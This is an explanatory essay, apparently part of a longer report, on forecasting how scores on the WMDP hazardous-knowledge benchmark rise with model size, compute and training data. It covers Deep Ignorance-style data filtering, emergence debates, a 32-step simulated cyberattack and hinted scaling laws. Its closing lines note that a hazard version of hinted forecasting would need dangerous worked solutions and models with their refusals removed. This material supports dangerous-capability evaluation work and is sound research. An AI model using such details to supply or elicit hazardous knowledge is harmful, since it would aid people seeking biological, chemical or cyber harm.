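Models from different developers differ in even more ways besides size. Wang and Huang ran small open-weight models on a single consumer graphics card and gave them 18 tasks that each required producing files, which a program then checked. Their study is mainly about harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and decides when it has finished. But in an earlier run of the same tasks, a Qwen model with 4.7 billion parameters had outscored the 35.5-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model described above. Wang and Huang conclude that parameter count does not rank models from different families by capability, and they use the large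 model only as a reference point for size and running cost.

Ranking by active parameters would have put these two models in the right order (4.7 billion against about 3 billion). This gives the active count some support, but one pair of models is weak evidence. The tasks also reward reliable tool use and finishing the work, so a model that knows many facts might do better on a multiple-choice test than its results here suggest.

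The FAR.AI scores show the same difficulty on WMDP itself. Interpolating between the Llama models' scores puts Qwen-2.5 7B level with a Llama of about 12 billion parameters in biology, 5 billion in chemistry and 36 billion in cybersecurity. The chemistry figure is rough because that test is short, but adding 5 points to Qwen's score would raise that figure only to about 11 billion. Qwen's efficiency relative to Llama therefore can't be expressed as a single factor. It varies by subject, presumably because the two developers trained on different mixtures of text.

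### Observational scaling laws

Ruan and colleagues developed observational scaling laws for this situation. An ordinary scaling law needs a series of models trained in the same way, which is expensive to make, and most public families contain only three to five sizes. Ruan and colleagues instead used about 100 public models from many developers and estimated the differences between families.

The main analysis starts with a table of scores for 77 models in 21 families, all tested before any training as chat assistants. The scores come from eight standard benchmarks of general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and similar abilities. They tend to rise and fall together, so the table contains less independent information than its size suggests.

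The next step is principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores along which the models differ most, then the one that explains most of the remaining variation, and so on. The first component accounts for nearly 80% of the variation among the models and the first three for about 97%, so three numbers can replace all eight scores with little loss of information. Ruan and colleagues interpret the first component as general capability, the second as reasoning in mathematics and code, and the third mainly as programming.

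They then relate these numbers to compute. Within a family, the capabilities $S_m$ of a model $m$ rise in nearly a straight line with the logarithm of its training compute $C_m$:

$$S_m \approx \theta_f \log C_m + \nu_f$$

The subscript $f$ marks values specific to a model family. One family may start higher than another or gain more from each tenfold increase in compute. Like $S_m$, $\theta_f$ and $\nu_f$ each contain three numbers, so a family can be efficient at turning compute into programming ability but average at turning it into general knowledge.

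Finally, they fit a formula from capabilities to the score they want to predict, using $E_m$ for the model's error rate on that test:

$$\log\frac{E_m}{1-E_m} \approx \beta^{\top} S_m + \alpha$$

The left side maps an error rate between 0 and 1 to a number with no upper or lower limit, so a straight line in capability becomes an S-shaped curve in the score. The weights $\beta$ and the constant $\alpha$ have no family subscript because they are the same for every model family. The central assumption is that two models with the same capabilities will get about the same score on the new test, regardless of their family or training compute.

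To check this, Ruan and colleagues fitted their formulas to 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama-2 7B, then predicted the scores of 30 models trained with more. On tasks such as unscrambling words and multiplying two-digit numbers, predictions from capabilities were much more accurate than predictions from compute. Pooling model families with different efficiencies put the compute predictions at a disadvantage, but a forecaster who draws one curve through models from several developers makes the same mistake. The team also published its fitted formulas in May 2024, and their predictions held up well that September when compared with the scores of 20 newer models, including Llama-3.1 405B.

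For hazard scores, this suggests running WMDP on a varied set of existing models, fitting the scores to general capability, and predicting a new model's score from its ordinary benchmark results. The set need not be large, since in one test 12 well-chosen models gave almost the same accuracy as all 47. The method also works for closed models whose developers don't disclose compute.

But it needs benchmark results, which don't exist for a model that hasn't been trained yet. For such a model, the forecaster has to go back to the compute formula and assume that the developer's next model will be about as efficient as its last. The benchmarks also can't separate strong models from one another if every strong model scores close to 100% on all eight.

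### How closely WMDP follows general capability

An index of general capability is useful here only if WMDP scores track it. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Safetywashing*, a study of whether safety benchmarks measure anything besides general ability. They took the first principal component of 12 ordinary benchmarks as a capability score for each of 26 chat models, then calculated the rank correlation between that score and the score on each WMDP subject. A rank correlation of 1 means the two measures put the models in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated.

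| WMDP subject | Correlation with capability score | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Chemistry | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.86 | 0.86 |

The paper reports these correlations as negative because Ren and colleagues reversed the WMDP scores so that a higher score means a safer model.

By this measure WMDP is much like an ordinary test of ability. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, correlates at 0.78 with the same capability score, and QuALITY, a reading test with long passages, correlates at 0.89. In the table, compute does about as well as the capability score, even across model families. The comparison is a bit loose, though, because Ren and colleagues had compute estimates for only 21 of the 26 models.

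High rank correlations are also easier to get when the models differ widely. The models tested ranged from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to the far more capable mixture-of-experts model Mixtral 8x22B, and almost any test of knowledge would rank those two correctly. The ranking on WMDP would probably be less predictable among leading models with similar general scores. A rank correlation also ignores the size of the differences, so it supports a forecast that a more capable model will score higher, but not of how many points higher.

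### Equal size and unequal knowledge

The link between general capability and hazard scores depends on what developers put in the training text. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately broke this link in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models from scratch, all with the same architecture and 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text each. By the formula above, each model took about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP to train. They trained one on ordinary text. For others, they first removed documents that seemed to contain knowledge related to biological threats.

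The filter searched for technical terms taken from a collection of biology papers. The stricter version removed every document with at least two of these terms, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main training run. A more lenient version, used only in a shorter final phase of training, passed the flagged documents to a second model that classified whether their content was actually a concern. The filtered models trained on some of the remaining text twice to keep the token counts equal.

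On the cleaned subset of WMDP biology questions, the filtered models scored substantially below the unfiltered model's 43.2%. O'Brien and colleagues also tested 1,076 of the questions in a harder format. They gave the model each question with one answer at a time, instead of all four together, and checked which answer it assigned the highest probability after correcting for length. In this format the filtered models scored no better than chance. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on common sense, reading and general knowledge outside biology.

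These models have the same total parameters, active parameters and compute, and about the same general capability, but different hazard scores. So no formula that uses only those quantities can correctly predict the hazard score of every model. The correlations in *Safetywashing* hold for models whose developers mostly trained on whatever text they could get, and they would weaken if many developers started filtering that text.

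The difference also lasted when O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models further on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models still resisted relearning it better than models with other safeguards did. But when the researchers gave a filtered model a passage containing the answer, it could use the passage. A filtered model with a search tool may therefore be able to supply information that its WMDP score suggests it lacks.

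It is unclear how far the result extends to larger models. The team stopped training once the unfiltered model reached about 50% on WMDP biology, because it aimed to test filtering rather than build a competitive model. If a model had a hundred times as many parameters and thirty times as much training text, that text would include many more documents that the filter missed, and the model might learn more from each. It might also infer some of the missing facts from the general biology that the filter leaves in. The experiment covered only biology, and filtering would probably be harder for cybersecurity, since much of what an attacker needs to know is ordinary programming.

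Filtering can also fail outright, as it did with gpt-oss, and outsiders often can't tell whether it worked. According to O'Brien and colleagues, several leading developers have mentioned filtering harmful content from their training text, but none has said precisely what it removed, how much, or how it checked the result. A forecaster who finds such a model well below the hazard curve may not know whether the filter or something else explains the low score.

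### Which axis to use

For a larger model from the same family, trained in the same way, compute is the best measure to project from. Parameter count works nearly as well if the models were trained on the same number of tokens, as the three Llama-3.1 models almost were. For an existing model from another family, an index of general capability is better because it reflects how efficiently the developer used its compute. Total parameters are the right measure for estimating how much memory someone would need to run the model. For a model with filtered training text, none of these measures is reliable, so it is better to test the model directly.

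A model that has not been trained yet is the hardest case, and a parameter count alone gives very little information about it. A ten-trillion-parameter mixture-of-experts model with 100 billion active parameters and 30 trillion training tokens would take 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, less than half as much as Llama-3.1 405B. A dense model with the same total parameters and training text would take a hundred times more. Anyone who projects a hazard score for "a ten-trillion-parameter model" has to specify which kind they mean.

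## From training loss to a multiple-choice score

Forecasters can predict a planned model's average loss fairly well from its parameter count and the amount of training text. Its WMDP score is harder to predict because several more calculations lie between the loss and the score, and some of them weaken the link with model size.

### What the loss formula predicts

Researchers usually measure loss on held-out text, which the model did not see in training. The loss on one token is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss formula given earlier predicts the average over all the tokens. In its usual notation, it is

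$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters $N$ and training tokens $D$. Researchers fit all five constants to models they have already trained.

If a developer splits a compute budget $C$ between parameters and text so as to make the loss as low as possible, the formula simplifies. As Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) show in *Small-Scale Experiments*, the loss above $E$ is then a power law in compute:

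$$L - E \propto C^{-\alpha\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}$$

With the illustrative values $\alpha = \beta = 0.3$, ten times the compute reduces the loss above $E$ by about 29%. Wolfe's *Scaling Laws for LLMs* summarises early experiments in which the loss fell steadily over eight orders of magnitude of compute, whereas the Llama hazard curve covers fewer than three.

But the average loss would barely change even if a model became far better at predicting text about dangerous virology. Suppose that one in every 100,000 tokens of the held-out text comes from a passage on that subject. If the loss on those tokens fell from 3 to 2, the average would fall by 0.00001.

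### From a probability to a mark

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, follow the calculation for one multiple-choice question at a time:

1. Start with the loss on the correct answer, $-\ln p_c$.
2. Convert it to the probability of the correct answer, $p_c$.
3. Divide by the total probability of all four options, which gives $p_c/(p_c+p_1+p_2+p_3)$, where $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$ belong to the wrong answers.
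4. Mark the question right if the correct answer has the highest probability of the four, and wrong otherwise.

The team tested five families of open-weight models with up to 13 billion parameters on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. They included checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training, to cover more levels of training compute. For every question, they calculated how closely each of these quantities followed training compute.

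On ARC Challenge, a set of hard school science questions, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. Converting it to a probability left the rank correlations unchanged, because the models stayed in the same order. Dividing that probability by the total probability of the four options cut the share of questions above 0.75 to 40%, and marking answers right or wrong weakened the correlations further. Schaeffer and colleagues found that these measures ranked the same way by correlation in more than 80% of the combinations of benchmark, model family and summary statistic that they checked.

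The incorrect answer options make the score harder to predict. In the invented example below, a small and a large model answer two questions, and on both the large model gives the correct answer three times as much probability as the small model does.

| | Question 1, small model | Question 1, large model | Question 2, small model | Question 2, large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
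| Most plausible wrong answer | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Other two wrong answers together | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Correct answer's share of the four | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Mark | Right | Right | Right | Wrong |

The loss on the correct answer falls from 2.3 to 1.2 for both questions, yet accuracy drops from 100% to 50%. This can happen when a model learns what kind of answer fits before it learns which one is true. For example, a model trained on more text about Australia might give more probability to both Canberra and Sydney as the capital. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of correct and wrong answers tend to rise together with compute. But among questions where the correct answer had the same probability, the probability of the wrong answers could differ by many orders of magnitude.

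They argue that these shifts don't average out over a benchmark, because a shift between two wrong answers matters only if one of them is close to overtaking the correct one. This seems right, but it doesn't make hazard scores impossible to predict. With 3,668 questions, many of the accidental gains and losses should still cancel, and the average WMDP scores of the Llama and Qwen families rose steadily with size. A more serious problem would be a systematic change, such as larger models getting much better at rejecting the wrong answers in one subject. A forecast based only on the correct answer's probability would miss it.

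WMDP's format also makes the answer choices compete for probability from the start. A model that has learned the format gives nearly all its probability to the letters A, B, C and D, so one letter can gain only what the others lose.

### The two-step forecast for Llama-3.1 405B

Meta forecast a benchmark score for its largest Llama 3 model before training it. The method in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* starts with the loss on the benchmark's correct answers instead of the average loss on general text.

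In the first step, Meta trained models with 40 million to 16 billion parameters, using between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² FLOP each. It took the best model at each level of compute, fitted a straight line between compute and the loss on ARC Challenge's correct answers, and extended the line to 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The second step converts that loss into accuracy with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve. For a four-option test with no faulty questions, such a curve could have the form

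$$\text{accuracy} = 0.25 + \frac{0.75}{1+e^{k(\ell-\ell_0)}}$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on the correct answer, $\ell_0$ is the loss at the middle of the curve, and $k$ sets its steepness. Meta fitted its sigmoid to the small models together with its older Llama 2 models, which had taken more compute.

Meta reports that the forecast "only slightly underestimates" the final model's score, but doesn't say by how many points. This is a good result, because the first step extrapolates across a factor of 3,800 in compute. The second step extrapolates much less far, since the largest Llama 2 model used about a fiftieth of the 405B model's compute. ARC Challenge is also fairly easy for a strong model, and a forecast near the top of an S-curve can't be off by much.

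If $k = 5$ in the formula, a value invented for convenience, an error of 0.1 in the predicted loss moves the accuracy forecast by about 9 points in the middle of the curve, where accuracy is 62.5%. At 95% accuracy, the same error moves it by only 2 or 3 points. Llama-3.1 405B scores 62% on WMDP's cybersecurity questions, so a similar forecast for that subject would fall on the steepest part of the curve.

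Predicting scores directly from model size can also fail over much smaller increases in size. In *Scaling Laws Under the Microscope*, Ivgi, Carmon and Berant (2022) trained very small models and used them to predict the scores of one about ten times larger, with 85 million parameters. Their fits between size and training loss had an $R^2$ above 0.99, meaning they accounted for more than 99% of the variation. For scores on nine tasks, $R^2$ ranged from 0.749 to 0.998. They predicted the larger model's accuracy on a sentiment test almost exactly, but on RACE, a multiple-choice reading exam, they predicted 56.1% and the model got 61.8%. These models were trained further on each task, which isn't done when scoring models on WMDP.

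### Whether equal loss means equal capability

A forecaster who uses the formula for general loss has to assume that two models with equal loss would score about the same on the test. Lourie and colleagues argue that this holds as long as the models are trained on the same data, even if they differ in size or design.

Most of the evidence for this comes from *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025), which compared the loss of more than 6,000 checkpoints on general text with their loss on the correct answers of common benchmarks. For models trained on the same text, the points fell along a smooth curve. Model size had almost no effect on the curve, and how the model splits text into tokens had only a minor one. Even replacing the usual transformer with Mamba, which works quite differently, moved the curve very little.

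Changing the training text shifted the curve a lot, so two models with the same general loss could have clearly different losses on the benchmark answers. Even removing duplicate documents from one collection of text shifted the curve slightly. Lourie and colleagues accept this limit and say their methods suit research on model design much better than research on data.

The claim for fixed data looks solid for broad averages but has less support for hazard scores. Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured the loss on correct answers, so their curves don't show how likely the models found the wrong answers. Lourie and colleagues measured accuracy, and their models followed a common trend, but they used only a few easy tests and models with at most 134 million parameters. None of these tests focuses on rare facts.

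Lu and Zhang (2026), in *What the Loss Curve Misses*, found a case where the claim fails slightly for rare facts even with identical data. They trained pairs of small models on biographies of invented people, some of whom appeared once and others up to 256 times. One model in each pair used ordinary 16-bit arithmetic and the other simulated 4-bit arithmetic, which takes less computation but is less precise. When the two had equal loss, the 4-bit model needed about 1.2 times as many exposures to a fact to recall it equally well. For the biographies mixed into web text, matching the loss meant comparing a finished 4-bit model with a 16-bit model that was still in training, which probably made the gap look smaller than it was.

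Changing the training data can produce a much larger gap than that. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models had far less knowledge of hazardous biology than their unfiltered one, despite about the same general ability. So general loss may be a reasonable guide to hazard scores among models that one developer trained on the same text, but it is a poor guide for comparing Llama with Qwen or for predicting the scores of a new generation trained on different text.

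### How models learn rare facts

A model is much more likely to learn a fact that appears often in its training text. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) took sets of trivia questions and, for each question, counted the training documents that mentioned both its subject and its answer. BLOOM-176B, an open-weight model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25% of questions with around ten such documents and more than 55% of those with 10,000.

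The rarer questions don't seem to have been inherently harder, since people who could read the relevant text did best on the questions with the fewest documents. Kandpal and colleagues also removed the relevant documents for some questions and retrained a 4.8-billion-parameter model. Its accuracy fell sharply on questions that had previously had many documents, which is good evidence that the documents themselves had raised accuracy.

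Larger models need fewer relevant documents to answer a question correctly. On questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, accuracy in the BLOOM family rose almost linearly with the logarithm of parameter count ($R^2 = 0.98$), but so slowly that Kandpal and colleagues estimated a model would need about a quadrillion parameters to do well. That is more than 5,000 times the size of the largest BLOOM model, so the estimate is not very reliable. It also assumes that the training text stays the same as the model grows. *LongTail-Swap* (2025) instead kept model size fixed and varied the amount of training text. Small models trained on 100 million words handled rare words better than those trained on 10 million, even when the words had appeared equally often in both sets. It is still unclear how the gains from larger models and more text combine.

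In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026, not the lead author of the WMDP paper) found a similar straight line in far larger and newer models. Li's test has 1,400 questions in seven levels of obscurity, from well-known facts to the research of little-cited computer scientists. Across 93 open-weight models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, the score was roughly linear in the logarithm of model size ($R^2$ = 0.91). At a given size, newer models knew hardly more of these facts than older ones.

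For mixture-of-experts models, total parameters predicted the score better than active parameters, with an $R^2$ of 0.67 against 0.41. This favours the higher of the two forecasts for the example model with 1 trillion total and 49 billion active parameters, at least for questions that test only recall. Some WMDP questions test more than recall. Li's test also dropped questions that a weaker reference model got right and a stronger one got wrong, which would make scores rise more smoothly with size.

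At least one experiment found a sudden jump in recall rather than a steady rise. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text and trained models with 14 million to 410 million parameters on the mixture. Models below a certain size recalled almost none of the biographies, while models slightly above it recalled most of them. This threshold was higher when biographies made up a smaller share of the text. Longer training barely helped models below the threshold. When a fifth of the text was biographies, a 70-million-parameter model saw each one about 3,000 times and still recalled almost none of them.

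Gu and colleagues attribute this to limited capacity. Training favours whatever reduces the average loss most for the capacity it uses. A small model does better by learning common patterns in web text, and only a larger one has room left for rare facts. They related the threshold to model size with a power law and found a similar relationship for real facts from Wikipedia.

The straight lines and the sudden jumps are compatible. In Gu and colleagues' experiment, all the biographies were about equally common, so the models crossed the threshold for all of them at nearly the same size. Li's questions vary widely in obscurity. Each level of obscurity follows its own S-curve, with more obscure facts needing larger models, and the average of the seven staggered S-curves looks much like a straight line.

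The facts tested by WMDP's biology questions probably vary in rarity too, which would help to explain why scores rise smoothly. But Llama-3.1 405B already answers 85% of the questions correctly, and apart from faulty questions, those it misses are likely to be about rarer facts. If these facts are similarly rare, scores could stay almost flat for a while and then rise quickly, and researchers couldn't predict this from smaller models' average scores. They could check for it by counting the documents relevant to each WMDP question in a public collection of training text, as Kandpal and colleagues did for trivia, and plotting a separate hazard curve for each level of rarity.

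## Smooth, sudden and irregular rises with scale

Anyone who projects a hazard score assumes that the formula fitted to the measured models still holds for larger ones. But the formula might change at some larger size, which statisticians call a structural break. A break within the measured range shows up as a bend in the curve, but the measured scores give no sign of a break beyond that range, so a formula can fit all of them closely and still give a bad forecast.

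### Four shapes of curve

When scaling is smooth, scores rise steadily over the whole range of sizes. For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same text. The models' scores on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions without answer options, improved from the start as the training loss fell.

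Emergence means that scores stay near the floor over many model sizes and then rise quickly. This happened on MMLU, the general-knowledge test, where guessing would score 25%. Ganguli and colleagues report that every version of DeepMind's Gopher model with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, while the version with 280 billion parameters scored 60%.

In inverse scaling, scores fall as models grow. When TruthfulQA came out in 2021, the larger models in a family generally gave less truthful answers to its questions, which invite common misconceptions. In U-shaped scaling, scores fall and then recover. One example is Hindsight Neglect, a test in which models judge whether a bet was worth taking when the odds favored it but it lost, or the reverse. OpenAI reported in 2023 that accuracy on this test had fallen with size among its earlier models, and that GPT-4 reversed the trend.

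A forecaster who had only the small models' scores would have projected a nearly flat line for MMLU and a further decline for Hindsight Neglect, and both forecasts would have been badly wrong.

### Emergence as a product of the scoring rule

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that many sudden rises come from the way researchers score answers. (Schaeffer also led the 2024 study of answer probabilities described above.) The argument runs as follows:

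1. As a model family grows, its loss per token falls smoothly, for instance as the power law $\ell(N) = (N/c)^{-\alpha}$.
2. The probability of getting a token right is $p = e^{-\ell}$, so it rises smoothly too.
3. Many tests give credit only if the whole answer is right. If the answer has $m$ tokens and the errors are independent, the model gets credit with probability $p^m$.
4. When $m$ is large, $p^m$ stays close to zero until $p$ is high, and then climbs quickly.

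A graph of scores can therefore bend sharply even when nothing in the models changed suddenly. A short test makes the bend look even sharper. On a 100-question test, a model that gets one question in a thousand right will usually score zero, the same as a model that can't do the task at all.

GPT-3's jump in three-digit addition shows how much the scoring rule can matter. Between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, accuracy on whole sums rose tenfold, from 8% to 80%. If every answer had three digits and the model got each digit right independently, accuracy per digit would be the cube root of those scores, and would have only about doubled, from 43% to 93%.

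Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-3 models with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted the wrong tokens in each answer instead of requiring a perfect answer, the same outputs improved steadily with model size. When they kept the strict rule but added test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. They also examined claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92% of the claims involved either an exact match with the target text or a right-or-wrong mark on a multiple-choice question, which is the rule WMDP uses. The jumps that Google's LaMDA models had shown under the multiple-choice rule disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the model's probabilities.

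The 92% figure would mean less if most BIG-Bench tasks used those two rules, but many tasks have several scores, and scores under other rules rarely showed a jump. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) also objects to the formula that Schaeffer and colleagues used to look for jumps, which divides the total rise by the median step between neighbouring sizes. If four models of increasing size score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the formula gives 85 ÷ 10 = 8.5, which is too low to count as emergence even though the last step is a jump of 70 points.

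The first premise is the easiest to doubt, because a smooth fall in average loss doesn't guarantee a smooth fall on any one task. Schaeffer and colleagues say the independence assumption in the third premise is false, although it gives curves much like the observed ones. They claim only that scoring explains some of the reported jumps, and leave open whether others are real.

### A 32-step task

The same arithmetic applies to long practical tasks, such as breaking into a computer network. Suppose a task has 32 steps and an attempt ends at the first failure. If a model succeeds at each step with probability $p$, it finishes the task with probability $p^{32}$.

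| Success at each step | Full completion | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1% | 4.0 |
| 90% | 3% | 8.7 |
| 95% | 19% | 15.3 |
| 98% | 52% | 23.3 |

When success per step rises from 90% to 98%, completing every step goes from rare to more likely than not. Someone who recorded only full completions would see almost none until success per step passed 90%. The average number of completed steps gives much earlier warning.

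The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has a simulated cyberattack with 32 steps. One model completed 16 steps on average, and a later one finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. If the simulation worked like the table, the first model would have succeeded at about 95.3% of steps and finished about 22% of its attempts. The second would have needed to succeed at about 96.3% of steps to finish 3 in 10. A difference of one percentage point in the success rate per step could therefore account for both results. With only ten attempts, 3 successes are also compatible with a true completion rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

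In a real attack, some steps are much harder than others, and a model can often retry after a mistake. One very hard step in the middle could keep the average near 16 and full completions at zero until a model got past it. Both measures would then jump together. A smoother scoring rule would help only if it recorded progress within the hard step.

More attempts would give better estimates, but they are expensive. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of one attempt at AISI's simulation with a leading model at roughly $3,000 to $5,000. A model with a 3% chance of completing the simulation on each attempt would have about a 74% chance of failing all of its first ten. A tester would need about 99 attempts, costing roughly $300,000 to $500,000, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

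### Jumps that survive a change of scoring

Du and colleagues tested directly whether continuous scores remove the jump on MMLU. Their models, regardless of size, scored at chance until the training loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. The same threshold appeared for a Chinese exam and for school mathematics problems in English and Chinese.

The team then rescored the two exams by the probability that the model gave to the correct option. This measure has no right-or-wrong cutoff, but it also showed no real improvement until the loss reached the threshold. The Brier score did improve earlier. However, a model that gives each of four options a probability of 25% gets a Brier score of

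$$(1-0.25)^2 + 3 \times 0.25^2 = 0.75,$$

and lower is better. Above the loss threshold, the models were still doing no better than 0.75. They had become less confident in their wrong guesses without learning any answers. Since LaMDA's jumps disappeared under the Brier score, some of that smooth improvement might have had the same cause.

For a fixed amount of training text, a threshold in loss implies a threshold in model size. Du and colleagues write the loss as $L(N) = L_\infty + (N_0/N)^{\alpha}$, where $L_\infty$ is the loss that remains however large the model is. The loss falls below a threshold $\eta$ once

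$$N > N_0\,(\eta - L_\infty)^{-1/\alpha}.$$

A forecaster who has only smaller models can't estimate $\eta$ from their scores. Du and colleagues suspect that only hard tests have such thresholds. The multiple-choice format alone can't explain the jump, because scores on a reading exam with much the same format rose smoothly. The value 2.2 applies only to Du and colleagues' training text and tokenizer, and they warn that larger models may have no new thresholds.

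Small models also provide evidence of real jumps. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes models that learned to add numbers and were then tested on longer sums than those in their training data. Their results fell into separate clusters depending on the random seed, the number that sets a run's random starting point, and the clusters remained when a continuous score was used. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary. If large models also depend on the seed in this way, even a correct forecast for the average run could be wrong for a developer's single run.

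*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reviews a third explanation, that some apparently new abilities combine older ones: memory, knowledge of language and picking up a task from examples in the prompt. Whether emergence is sudden was still in dispute in October 2026, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proposes that a claim of emergence should hold up across different scoring rules, prompts and subsets of questions, and when checked against the mechanism inside the model.

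Both sides seem to be partly right. Strict scoring makes smooth progress look sudden on tasks with long answers, but some tests also have a threshold that remains however they are scored. For hazards, the strict score may be what ultimately matters, because an attack that fails at step 31 still fails. A graded score is more useful for detecting that a model is getting close to success.

### How often scores scale predictably

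The examples so far could be unusual cases. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, tried to find out how common they are by re-examining 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues. They called a task predictable if its score was close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, such as

$$y = a\,e^{cx} + b,$$

where $x$ is the loss on held-out text and $y$ is the score. Only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%) met this standard.

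The other 28 tasks fell into five groups. Scores got worse with scale in one group, changed direction in another, improved with a lot of noise in a third, and showed no trend in a fourth. The fifth group showed breakthroughs, where scores followed an S-curve that is hard to extend from its flat early part. A breakthrough may still follow a regular formula, so 39% is only the share of tasks that suited one simple kind of forecast, and the rest might be predictable in other ways.

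The results also depended on the experimental set-up. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that appeared in both the study by Gadre and colleagues and a later one by Magnusson and colleagues, and show three whose trends differed. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning, changed direction in the first study, which used fewer answer options, among other differences, and improved cleanly in the second. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend in the second study because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. MMLU scores improved in both studies, but the amount of noise differed greatly.

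Even the choice of held-out text used to measure loss could reverse a comparison between training datasets. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, models trained on one dataset seemed to improve sooner than models trained on another when Lourie and colleagues measured loss on general web text. The order reversed when they measured loss on computer code.

Lourie and colleagues note that both studies may share unnoticed biases, and that better methods may overcome the problems they found under current practice. The 46 tasks come from established tests of general ability, so 39% is not the probability that a given hazard curve is predictable. The WMDP curves look better than most of the curves for those tasks. If scores were unrelated to size, five models would rank in order of size only once in 120 times, yet both the Llama and the Qwen models did so in all three subjects.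 This is good evidence of a trend, but little evidence of its shape beyond the largest model.

### Hinted scaling laws

If every small model scores zero, their scores show no trend to extend to larger models. Van Adrichem and colleagues at Stanford University get around this by giving the models hints in controlled amounts. They measure how scores change with the amount of help and the size of the model, then calculate what a large model would score with no help.

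The hint level $H$ measures how much help a model gets, and $H = 0$ is the original test. The team tried three ways of giving hints. In truncation, the model gets the first part of a worked solution, so at $H = 0.3$ it gets the first 30%. In masking, it gets the whole solution with a random share of the words hidden. Both methods leave out the final answer. In logit mixing, scores from a stronger model (the teacher) for each possible next token are multiplied by $H$ and added to the tested model's scores throughout the answer.

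Accuracy rose smoothly with the hint level. The team mainly used the Delphi models, which share a training recipe but differ in size and amount of training, and tested them on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Without hints, the Delphi models scored near zero until training compute reached 10²² FLOP. With half the words of the solution visible, every model trained with at least 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP scored above 7%.

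More help also had much the same effect as more compute, so one formula could describe both:

$$\text{accuracy}(C,H) = \max\!\left(F,\; B + \frac{A-B}{1+e^{-(\beta_1 C+\beta_2 H+\beta_3)}}\right)$$

Here $C$ is the base-10 logarithm of training compute. $A$ and $B$ are the upper and lower limits of an S-curve, and $F$ is a floor that keeps the prediction flat until the S-curve rises above it. The three $\beta$ values set the position of the S-curve and how strongly compute and hints move a model along it. For example, if $\beta_1$ were 1 and $\beta_2$ were 4, a hint level of 0.5 would add 2 to the sum in the exponent, as would a hundredfold increase in compute.

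Hints help with the forecast because a small model with a lot of help reaches parts of the S-curve that it could never reach alone. After fitting the formula to small models at all hint levels, the team sets $H$ to zero and $C$ to the large model's compute.

The team used logit mixing and only models trained with up to 10²⁰ FLOP to forecast the score of a model trained with 10²³ FLOP, a thousand times as much. The forecast was within 3 percentage points of the model's actual score of 25.9%. An ordinary S-curve fitted to the same small models without hints gave a forecast that was 13 points too low. Its forecast was still 12 points too low when the fit included models trained with up to 10²² FLOP.

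The team ran similar forecasts for four families of finished chat models, using competition mathematics problems (AIME) and very hard questions from many academic fields (Humanity's Last Exam). Across all the forecasts, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. Some of the ordinary forecasts were far off. One based on the two smallest Qwen-2.5 models put the 32-billion-parameter model at nearly 100% on AIME, but it scored 12%. The forecast with hints, averaged over masking and truncation, was off by 3 points.

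These results are impressive, but there are reasons for caution. The main comparison leaves out cases where every model in a family already scored above zero, which is where an ordinary curve has the best chance of forecasting well. Only one of the five families, Delphi, was designed as a scaling series. The logit-mixing forecasts also had a mean error of 10.2 points with the original single run at each level of compute, compared with 3.3 points when the team averaged over several seeds.

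Nobody has shown that the method works for hazard tests. Van Adrichem and colleagues say that they did not try it on safety evaluations, though they think it would be worthwhile. A hazard version would need:

- a verified worked solution to each task, which for biology or chemistry could itself be a dangerous document
- a series of comparable models, preferably with several training runs at each size
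- models with their refusals removed, since a refusal would look like a lack of ability
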